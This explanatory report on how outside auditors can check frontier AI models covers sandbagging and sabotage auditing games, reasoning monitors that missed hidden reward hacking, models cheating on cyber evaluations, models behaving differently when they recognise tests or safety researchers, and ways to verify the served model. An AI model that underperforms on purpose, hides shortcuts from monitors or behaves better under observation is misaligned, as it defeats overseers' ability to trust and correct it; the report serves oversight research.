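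Auditors do better when a model isn't hiding its behavior. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an AI agent identified three models that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic openly, and raised no alarm about two harmless ones. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team built five models to fool another team of auditors, and two of the models deliberately underperformed on tests. The auditors at first classified only one of the five correctly and wrongly accused all three harmless models. Once they could train the models, they still classified only two correctly, so certifying that a model was or wasn't underperforming on purpose could have done harm.

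Auditors can use training data for more than finding hidden aims. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and researchers traced this to particular training data. An auditor can also check whether a test's questions were in the training data, in which case a high score might reflect memorization rather than ability. But nobody can read all of a frontier model's training data, so the auditor has to search or sample it. Anthropic warns that the data causing a problem may be extremely rare, and that some problems may not come from any specific data.

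### Written reasoning

Auditors can read a model's written reasoning without special tools. In OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, researchers had one model read another's reasoning for signs of cheating on programming tasks. Reading the reasoning could catch cheating far more effectively than watching actions and outputs alone, even when the monitoring model was weaker than the one it monitored.

A model's written reasoning is less reliable if training has taught the model to leave things out. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that penalized shortcuts such as exploiting a flaw in the grading. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, explain that the penalty accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. During the run, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became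 61% less frequent. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start.

An auditor who read only the model's reasoning would have missed about 11% of shortcuts at the beginning and 36% at the end. The auditor would have seen far fewer mentions of cheating and might have reported an improvement while the model was cheating more.

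Google gives this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. An auditor who wants to rely on that text should therefore ask for the training records and check whether training penalised it. Some models also have more control over their reasoning than others. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on a test of this ability than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test did not exist yet.

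### Company records

Brundage and colleagues list more than 30 kinds of information that a company could give an auditor, most of them ordinary business records.

Usage logs record what people asked a system to do and how it responded, so they are the natural evidence for checking Fernhill's claim about improper refunds. But Fernhill decides what to record and how long to keep it. A log may also show that the agent paid a refund but not whether the customer's story was true.

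Auditors disagree about how much to rely on real use. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed, because models may behave differently in tests. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the non-profit AI lab Transluce, objects that random samples of real use don't let auditors anticipate new problems. Fernhill's logs, for example, could show how often customers trick the agent today, but not what would happen if Fernhill doubled the refund limit.

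Internal test results show what a company knew before it released a model. Even complete and accurate results can understate the model's abilities if the testers gave it too little time or too few tools.

An incident report is strong evidence that something went wrong, and an auditor can trace how staff at the company responded to it. The number of reports is harder to interpret. If Fernhill files 40 a year and a rival files two, Fernhill may have the worse product or may look harder for problems. The auditor can compare the reports with complaints from users and warnings from outside researchers. If a researcher told Fernhill about a serious flaw in March and Fernhill has no record of it, the auditor has found a weakness in the reporting process.

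Board papers and minutes can show who approved a release and what material the directors had at the time. They are poor evidence of what people left unsaid or agreed outside the meeting. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to understand how a company produces its documents and what incentives the writers have, since this affects how far to trust the documents.

### Interviews with staff

Chiodo thinks that auditors "need access to people, primarily", and that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none.

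Suppose Fernhill's test log shows that it ran the biological-weapons test on 28 April. The log could be accurate and still not show that the team had wanted another two weeks. An engineer might mention this in a five-minute conversation, and might add that the model had no web search during the test. The auditor would then know to ask who set the deadline and whether web search would have changed the result.

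Chiodo's comparison is exaggerated for a claim like "we ran the test", which a good log can settle. It is more convincing for questions about how a company makes decisions, because staff can explain which documents matter and where practice differs from policy. Brundage and colleagues list informal conversations and attendance at meetings as evidence, alongside formal interviews. But staff can misremember events or repeat the official version, so the auditor should check important statements against records and ask more than one person. Auditors who become friendly with staff may also find it harder to criticise them.

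The auditor also has to understand the answers. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs expertise in each role on the development team, and that it can't audit any role where it lacks that expertise. By that standard, an accountant could interview Fernhill's release manager but would need help to question the people who train the model.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues combine these kinds of evidence into four levels of audit, with deeper access at each one.

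| Level | Duration | Access to models | Access to the company | What the auditor still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Outputs from several versions, with filters on or off; written reasoning; word probabilities | Selected documents, an organisation chart, interviews with key staff | Most of the company's statements are true |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs and training data; all safeguards removable | Safety documents, decision records, past incidents, interviews across departments | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
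| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring | Any system, process or decision; all relevant staff | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | As AAL-3, with tamper-evident records and checks on the hardware | Several independent teams, unannounced inspections | Nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks |

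At AAL-1, an auditor can find dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. The auditor might conclude, for example, that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor could also reproduce the company's own tests and confirm that it followed its release procedure. This would be enough to catch sloppy practice or selectively chosen results, but probably not a secret training run or sophisticated fraud.

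To look for secret training runs, an auditor at AAL-3 would use compute accounting, which means tracking how a company uses its computing power and investigating any unexplained use. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments might need AAL-4, which should rule out significant deception, to verify an AI safety agreement between the US and China.

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year if people invested in standard methods and in ways to protect trade secrets. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with significant investment, and they called both dates uncertain. Reliable compute accounting is still technically difficult, and the highest level also depends on cryptographic records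 and hardware checks. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the levels above several million dollars a year.

The names of the levels can be confusing. Brundage and colleagues match the accountants' "reasonable assurance" to AAL-2. They call AAL-1 "limited assurance", but acknowledge that work at this level would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields. A reader who sees "limited assurance" in a report on an AI company needs to know which scale the auditor used.

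Higher levels also raise confidence in some claims more than in others. At AAL-3, auditors would have the weights and do extensive interpretability research, but in the experiments with planted behaviours, such research often failed to find them. An AAL-3 auditor might be highly confident that Fernhill had no secret training runs and still not know whether Fernhill 3 had a hidden aim.

### Why companies limit access

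A developer has good reasons not to hand all this over. Its training methods are trade secrets, and an auditor who also works for a rival could pass them on, even by accident. Every extra person or device with access to the weights gives a thief another way to steal them. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier AI companies have had research-related secrets stolen. Privacy law may restrict access to datasets, and export controls may prevent foreign members of an audit team from seeing some information.

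Other industries routinely protect confidential information that they have to share. Before a merger, companies often let a separate "clean team" study confidential information and keep its members away from decisions in which they would have a conflict of interest. An AI auditor could work at the developer's offices on monitored company devices, under a contract that makes the auditor liable for leaks. A lead auditor could divide the work so that few people see the most sensitive material.

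Auditors can run any analysis they like on a model indirectly, without being able to copy its weights, under an arrangement that Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access. Brundage and colleagues want such environments to protect the auditor too, by preventing the company from watching the tests and preparing for the next ones. OpenMined, which builds privacy software, has tried a version with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute using specially protected hardware, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. For private conversations or other sensitive records, an AI system could analyse the material and give the auditor a summary, but the auditor would then need evidence that the summary was accurate.

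A company can give auditors full access and still restrict what they publish. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving outside evaluators access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams, with the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that reserving the right to redact in a first proposal already defeats the purpose. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

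Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board, and in some cases to regulators, and a summary or redacted version to the public. That would make it harder for managers to hide a finding, though outsiders would still depend on the board or the regulator to act. If a company refuses access without an adequate reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion, with an independent process for settling disputes. The auditor should also list in the public report what the company refused to show, so that readers don't assume the auditor examined it and found no problems.

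## How much can testing a model prove?

Suppose Fernhill's auditor sends the refund agent 3,000 ordinary customer requests, and the agent handles every one correctly. If the test meets certain conditions, the auditor can calculate an upper limit on how often the agent fails, but can't conclude that it never fails.

### The arithmetic of a clean test

Let p be the chance that the agent fails on any one request. The chance that it handles a request correctly is then 1 − p, and the chance that it handles n independent requests in a row correctly is (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long clean run would take remarkable luck. Statisticians often draw the line at 5%, so the auditor looks for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

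(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes 3,000 trials with no failures, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than 1 request in 1,000. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher, a test of this size would show no failures at most 5% of the time. A single failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 4.7 divided by the number of trials, so the auditor would need about 4,700 trials to support the same claim.

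Whether 1 in 1,000 is good enough depends on how many people use the system. Suppose Fernhill 3 receives 10 million requests a day.

| Clean trials | Failure rate the test supports | Failures a day that this rate would allow |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | Below 1 in 1,000 | Up to 10,000 |
| 30,000 | Below 1 in 10,000 | Up to 1,000 |
| 3 million | Below 1 in a million | Up to 10 |
| 30 million | Below 1 in 10 million | Up to 1 |

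A large business could easily absorb ten improper refunds a day, but ten sets of working instructions for a nerve agent would be a serious danger. To support even a limit of ten a day, the auditor would need 3 million trials without a failure.

Aviation engineers met this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that testers running one copy would wait an average of more than 1.1 million years to see a failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

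Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. An observer who knows only that software has run for a certain time without failure should give it a 50% chance of running that long again without failure. Applied to requests instead of hours, their formula gives an agent that has handled 3,000 requests without failure a 50% chance of doing the same for another 3,000, but only a 0.03% chance for a day of 10 million requests.

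Littlewood and Strigini allow for other evidence, such as the developer's good record, but it helps less than an auditor might hope. In one of their examples, the buyer wants software with an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, and will test it for only a thousand. The test adds so little evidence that the buyer must essentially believe the software meets that standard before the test starts.

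AI testers have an advantage over aviation engineers because they can run thousands of copies of a model in parallel. A large company could run three million short conversations. But somebody has to judge the answers, and Butler and Finelli warned that this often takes longer than running the software. At two minutes per conversation, one person would need about 50 years of full-time work to judge three million. An AI grader is much faster but makes mistakes. If it misses one failure in ten at random, the limit rises slightly, to about 3.3/n. If it misses every failure of a particular kind, the test provides no evidence about failures of that kind.

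Testing is therefore a practical way to support modest claims, but claims about very rare disasters need other evidence. Supporting Fernhill's claim of fewer than one improper refund per 10,000 conversations would take at least 30,000 conversations without an improper refund, which an auditor could manage.

### When the formula doesn't apply

The formula assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the auditor writes 30 refund requests and has a computer reword each one 100 times. If the agent handles one version correctly, it will probably handle the other 99 correctly too. The 3,000 results therefore give the auditor little more information than 30 would, and 30 trials without a failure can only support an upper limit of about 10% on the failure rate.

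Fernhill could also repeat the whole test until one run has no failures, then show the auditor only that run. An agent that fails on exactly 1 request in 1,000 has a 5% chance of completing a 3,000-request test without a failure. If Fernhill runs 14 such tests on fresh sets of requests, it has a better than even chance of at least one run with no failures.

The test requests must also resemble the ones that customers send. Suppose 1% of customers write in Welsh, and the agent fails on 20% of their requests but never on anyone else's. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 500. A test of 3,000 English requests would always find no failures and would wrongly support a limit of 1 in 1,000. Littlewood and Strigini note that a program's reliability varies considerably from one user to another, and that nobody could use results from one environment to predict reliability in another. A test of Fernhill's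 agent at a bookshop may be a poor guide to how it will perform at an airline.

People who want the agent to fail search for an input that works, then use it repeatedly and share it. A weakness that ordinary customers would trigger once in a billion requests can then cause a failure every time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported in February 2026 on an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A universal jailbreak is an input that gets past a model's safeguards for many different requests. A failure rate on random requests is therefore nearly irrelevant to how well a system resists attack, and an auditor assessing that resistance should instead report how hard skilled attackers tried and what they found.

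Finally, the formula assumes that p stays the same, but developers change their models often. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a fix can make software less reliable, by any amount, and that the only apparent way to rule this out is to run the repaired version for a long time.

A new version can also be more capable. AISI tests models on a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an attack takes 32 steps. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10. Ten attempts each are too few to be sure that the later version was better at this task. But in 3 of 10 attempts, the later version also solved an industrial control simulation that no earlier model had solved. If an auditor had certified that the early version could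 not solve that simulation, the certification would not have been true of the later version.

### Why it is easier to show that a model can do something

A single success proves that a model can break into a particular test network. If the model fails ten times, it may lack the ability, or the tester may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time.

Elicitation is what testers call the effort to bring out a model's full ability. It includes writing better prompts, supplying tools, switching off safeguards, allowing more attempts and sometimes training the model further. AISI found that raising the usual limits on how much computing power an AI agent can use also changed which tasks the agent could solve and how fast AI appeared to be improving.

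The result of a test can depend on the number of attempts. AISI recorded 3 full successes in 10 attempts by Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones. If 30% is the model's true success rate, a tester who ran the attack once would have had a 70% chance of seeing no full success. That chance would fall to 34% with three attempts and about 3% with ten.

Successes can mislead as well. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a tester needs to read the record of what the model did before counting a success. A model may also have seen the questions before. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a way to run tests inside protected hardware, partly to prevent this. Failures are still harder to check than successes, because a tester can't tell from the record what the model would have done with a better tool.

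*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026 by the security testing company Irregular, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of "Hard" hacking challenges, up from 17% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges. An auditor can report that GPT-6 Astra solved none of those challenges under Irregular's conditions, but should not state that it lacks elite hacking skills.

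In August 2026, after preliminary tests but before it released the model, OpenAI wrote more carefully that it "cannot rule out" the "Critical" level of its safety framework. That level is for models that can, among other things, carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

### A network with a mistake in it

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network so far. Zero Energy belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built the network with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. The designers planted a route for attackers to find in The Last Ones but not in Zero Energy, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

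Each model started with a computer connected to the network but no login details. It had to take control of the research division's Windows computers by recovering a scrambled form of the administrator's password. AISI gave the models only this objective and switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking requests.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

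The arithmetic that bounds a failure rate also bounds a success rate. Twelve successes in 12 runs support, with 95% confidence, a success rate above 78% on this network. Twelve failures would be much less conclusive about a model's abilities, because even if the tester had elicited the model perfectly, they would still be compatible with a success rate of up to 22%.

AISI also disclosed that it had set up the network's router incorrectly, so models could fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network. They could use these to reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing computers, as AISI had intended them to.

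Despite the mistake, the models did compromise the network as AISI had built it, and their methods included original security research. But the results don't show that they would have succeeded as often, or at all, if the router had worked as planned. A real company can also have a badly configured router, but AISI had not meant to test that.

When an error in a test helps the model, testers can usually find it by tracing the steps the model took. An error that hinders the model, such as a broken tool, is harder to detect because it may produce only a series of failures that look like inability. When a model fails a test, an auditor should therefore check that the test could have been passed, for example by having a human expert complete it.

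Other conditions limit how far the result applies to real companies. Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers but no security staff or AI system responding to the attack. One Windows security feature was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small, had no real users and didn't use cloud services, which most organisations rely on. On the other hand, AISI noted that larger budgets, better supporting software or human guidance could have improved the models' results. The test did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. All 12 runs used one network, so even consistent results may not hold on others.

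### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model might notice clues such as an invented company name, an unusually neat moral dilemma or a question that sounds like an exam. It can also search for clues. In an experiment that AISI described in April 2026, an AI agent inside a closed test environment identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's research timeline.

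The 3/n formula can give far too low a limit if a model behaves better when it suspects a test. Suppose a model recognises 90% of test conversations and always behaves well in those, but sometimes misbehaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Only 300 of the auditor's 3,000 trials then provide evidence about real use, and the limit rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If the model recognises every test, no number of clean trials can limit how often it might misbehave in real use.

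In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of some tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 because it considered the results unreliable. The tests tempted the model to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a crime, and the model often mentioned that it might be in a test. Because all the tests were variants of three scenarios, Anthropic expected that the model had also recognised many of them without mentioning it (Anthropic's report, quoted in Willison 2025).

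Developers have since tried to measure recognition that a model doesn't put into words, using its internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness*, a digest of Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives figures for individual turns in test conversations:

| What Anthropic found | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| No awareness | 83.0% |
| Unclear signs in the model's internal activity | 9.4% |
| Awareness in internal activity only | 6.5% |
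| Awareness in the text only | 0.8% |
| Awareness in both | 0.3% |

An auditor who read only the text would have missed about six in seven of the turns with clear signs that the model was aware of being tested. In about 29% of conversations, Anthropic found signs that the model privately considered whether it was being tested. Anthropic judged that this rate was low enough, given its other evidence, for it to have a reasonably comprehensive understanding of how the model behaves in unusual cases. That judgement depends on how well the tools for reading the model's internal activity work.

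The problem persists in later models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models and, judging by its internal activity, appeared largely able to distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic had seen only modest effects on the model's behaviour. In its report on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic also described these models' evaluation awareness as significant and not always put into words.

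Estimates of how often a model recognizes a test depend on how researchers measure it. *Eval-suspicion (without full eval-awareness) probably still changes model behavior a lot* compares two figures for Claude Opus 4.8. The model mentioned being tested about 21% of the time, but when it saw a test conversation next to a real one, it picked out the test 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The second figure shows that the tests contain clues, though a model in ordinary use has no second conversation for comparison. *Measuring eval awareness*, a study from August 2026, does not settle which kind of measurement better captures the awareness that matters.

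There is much more evidence that models recognise tests than that recognising them changes their behaviour. But an auditor can't assume the effect is small, because the most worrying model would behave well only in situations that looked like tests.

### Models that recognise the tester

A model may also behave differently depending on who is asking. *User awareness in frontier models*, an August 2026 Transluce study by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, varied the user's identity while keeping the tasks the same.

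The researchers created 280 identities in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from outside AI, and ordinary Americans. They presented these identities to the model through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which already shows the model the user's account email address. They also added a short memory file with the user's name and job.

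For each identity, the researchers gave Claude the same set of about 100 items in each of four tasks. Claude had to predict its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimate its chance of solving hard problems, grade answers and respond to borderline harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the grading and Claude Sonnet 5 did the rest. The researchers then compared each identity's average result with the average for ordinary Americans.

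With well-known AI people, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had predicted and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve the problems. It gave grades 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. It stopped to reason more often, by 4 percentage points on the dilemmas and 10 on the borderline requests, but its average refusal rate on those requests did not change.

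These averages are small, but some people had a much larger effect. For Amanda Askell, who leads the work on Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence on the dilemmas fell by 5 points, nearly eight times the standard deviation among ordinary users. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat Askell's borderline requests as suspicious. Safety researchers made up only 23 of the 280 identities but had the five largest overall effects. Zhong and colleagues stress that the results are not evidence about the people named, and they found no sign that anyone had sought special treatment.

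To see whether this was limited to two Claude models, they compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Confidence fell in 22 of them, and the fall was statistically significant in 16. No model showed a statistically significant rise.

Newer models generally mentioned the user's identity less often in their written reasoning. GLM-4.6, an older Chinese model, did so in 64% of its written reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 30%. For the latest GPT and Claude models, the figure was below 3%, although their behaviour still changed. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, at 63%. When the researchers switched off Claude Sonnet 5's reasoning, most of the fall in confidence remained, so the change doesn't seem to depend on reasoning that an auditor could read. Steinhardt, who worked on the study, told Krywko that the field doesn't really know how to solve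 the problem.

The study mostly measured what models said about themselves in response to fixed prompts, not how well they performed important tasks. The researchers kept tasks that had shown an effect in a small pilot and dropped others, including one in which the model had to judge whether another model had cheated. The effect may therefore be weaker or absent on tasks with clear answers. In grading, three of four detailed scoring guides closed the gap.

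The people who produced the largest effects also differed between models. When the researchers repeated most of the study on GLM-5.2, Askell ranked 45th, and an invented person whose only connection to AI was an email address at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ranked second. That is one result among 280 identities, but it should worry an auditor who plans to log in with a work address. A sensible precaution would be to run the same test from several accounts, some indistinguishable from a customer's, and compare the results. This would not hide clues in the tasks themselves, and auditors disagree about whether sampling real use would solve that problem.

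### What a test report can say

A report on a dangerous capability should state what the testers did to elicit it, including the tools, the computing budget, the number of attempts and whether the safeguards were on. A report on a failure rate should state where the requests came from and who judged the answers. Both should be dated, since later evidence can change the conclusion. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because incidents during cyber evaluations had made the company less certain.

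For the clean test of Fernhill's refund agent, the auditor could write: "Between 2 and 6 November 2026, we tested version 3.1 of the agent with the settings and tools that customers use. We gave it 3,000 requests drawn at random from October's conversations, and our reviewers found no improper refunds. This supports, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 on similar requests, provided that the agent behaves the same way whether or not a request looks like a test. The result does not cover deliberate attacks or later versions."

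## How can an auditor know that the tested model is the one in use?

Fernhill's auditor tested version 3.1 of the refund agent in early November. By December, Fernhill could have trained the model further, rewritten its instructions or loosened a filter. The chat window would still look the same to a shop that relies on the audit.

Providers also have a financial reason to run something cheaper than the model they advertise. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calls this model substitution. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists several ways to do it, such as switching to a smaller model when demand is high, storing the weights less precisely, or cutting the model's reasoning short.

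The model in use can also change by accident. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's service that kept the model from choosing the most likely words. The bug went undetected for weeks, and some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

An auditor can check a model's identity from its file, from the hardware that runs it, from a mathematical proof or from its answers.

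### A fingerprint of the weights

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but if even one weight changes, the hash is completely different. With a good hash function, nobody has a practical way to make a second file that matches. The auditor computes the hash of the weights they tested and prints it in the report. Anyone with access to the weights in use can later hash them and compare the result with the one in the report. Fernhill can publish the hash safely because nobody can work back from it to the weights.

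Hashing a model's file takes very little computation compared with running the model. But a match shows only that two files are identical. Fernhill could keep the audited file on one server and use a different file on another to answer customers, so the auditor still has to trust Fernhill about which file is in use.

### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can run software in a sealed area called a trusted execution environment. The chip encrypts the area's memory with keys that the machine's operator doesn't have. It also records a hash of the software at launch and signs that hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A customer can compare the hash in this signed record, called an attestation, with the one in the audit report.

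Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built an audit around this:

1. The company loads its model into the sealed area and the auditor loads the test, both encrypted, so neither sees the other's material.
2. The hardware runs the test and signs a record that ties the hashes of the model and the test to the score. The record goes into a public log.
3. When a customer starts a session, the hardware checks that the model's hash matches the audited one and stops if it doesn't. Each reply then comes with a signed record linking it to the model and its score.

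The prototype ran a compressed model with 8 billion weights on ordinary processors. This cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with $0.12 for the uncompressed model on an unprotected graphics chip (GPU), which is what large models normally run on.

GPUs with secure modes have since greatly reduced the overhead of attestation. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, used Nvidia's H100 and measured less than 11% overhead for common operations. Their system can also attest to further training, compression and testing, so an auditor could check how a company got from one version of a model to the next. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested the newer B200. A model with 229 billion weights lost about 1.5% of its speed on four chips. Well-configured systems generally lost 1–3%,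 and badly configured ones 30–40%. Asad and Grunseid work for a company in the confidential computing business, and they did not test whether the protection holds.

They also used a single machine, whose eight GPUs have about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory in total. The most powerful models need several terabytes for their weights. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), which summarises a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, concludes that current secure hardware is typically unsuitable for running such models at scale.

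Anyone who relies on an attestation has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever has physical control of the machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks disclosed in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which someone fits a small device between a computer's memory and its socket and extracts secrets from the sealed area. Guards at a data centre make this hard for a thief, but they don't protect against the data centre's owner. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's version of the technology, lists the physical host among the parties that users must trust. An attestation from Fernhill is therefore more convincing if Fernhill rents its machines from an independent cloud company than if it owns them.

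### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that a reply came from a particular model without revealing the weights or requiring anyone to trust the hardware. The company first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the weights as a hash would. After the model replies, the company's computers express the whole calculation as a huge set of equations and combine them using random numbers that the company can't choose. If any equation is false, the combined check will almost certainly fail. Further random values hide the weights. The person checking the proof still has to trust the underlying cryptography and the checking software.

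Until recently, such proofs took too much computation to be practical for large models. Karvonen and colleagues cited a system that took 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. As late as April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* called them "computationally prohibitive" for models with tens of billions of weights.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve. It works on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model that uses about 16 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reports that it proves about 111 tokens a second on one H100 GPU. Song puts the proving time per GPU at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary server needs to process the same text.

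Solberg's own system, Sable, proves a 4,096-token request to a model with 32 billion weights in 92.5 seconds. The proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation itself and costs about 6.4 cents. Sable doesn't hide the weights completely, and Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs.

A busy service couldn't afford to prove every reply at these prices, but it could prove a sample. Suppose a shop randomly selects 300 of the agent's replies from the shop's own records and gives them to the auditor, and Fernhill proves that all 300 came from the audited model. By the 3/n rule, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the agent's replies to that shop came from anything else. At Solberg's price, the 300 proofs would cost about $19.

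The auditor has to check how much of a reply a proof covers. By default, a FlashProve proof checks a single token. An optional setting checks every token of a reply by a looser standard, but it would not detect that the provider had cut the reply short.

A more serious problem is that FlashProve's and Sable's proofs apply to a converted version of the model, not the one companies normally run. Ordinary models calculate with rounded decimals, and the results vary slightly with the hardware. The proofs require whole-number arithmetic that always gives the same result. In Solberg's tests, the converted 32-billion-weight model had the same most likely next token as the original 86.3% of the time. If Fernhill used this method, it would have to serve the converted version, and the auditor would have to test that version too.

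Song's system avoids the conversion by checking random parts of the original calculation and allowing for rounding errors. But at its default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% would take 6.6 times as many checks. The main demonstration used a model with only 0.6 billion weights.

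Similar proofs could cover parts of the audit itself. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a proposal called ZkAudit, in which a company commits to its training data and weights and proves that training on that data produced those weights. Auditors can then request calculations on both and receive answers with proofs that they are correct. For example, an auditor could learn whether the 300 refund requests in a test also appeared in the training data, without seeing the data. But training is much harder to prove than a single reply. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a related system and gives resource estimates only for models of up to 13 billion weights.

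### Comparing answers

An auditor can also compare a service's answers with those of a copy of the model known to be genuine. This needs no help from the provider, but simple versions work badly. Cai and colleagues trained software to tell a compressed model's text from the original's, and it did no better than guessing. Asking a model what it is reveals little more than its family name, and a provider can instruct it to give a false one. A provider can also recognise benchmark questions and send only those to the real model. The probabilities that a model gives to its words are much stronger evidence, but many providers don't release them.

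*API-TAIL* (2026) is a newer test that needs only text. The auditor sends 200 prompts and calculates how unlikely each reply would be if the advertised model had written it. Honest providers use different settings, which tend to shift all the scores together, so the method corrects for a common shift before counting the replies that are still unusually unlikely.

The researchers tried the test on 26 services that they considered honest and flagged none of them more than 6.9% of the time. When a provider secretly used another model for one request in ten, the test had at least a 69% chance of catching it in 13 of 16 settings. The 200 requests cost less than $0.16. But in one setting, the substitute was the previous release of the same model. There, the test never caught a provider that used the substitute for one request in ten, and caught only 7% of those that used it for one in four.

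API-TAIL requires the weights of the advertised model, so an outsider couldn't use it on Fernhill 3. An auditor with access to the weights could run API-TAIL inside Fernhill's offices.

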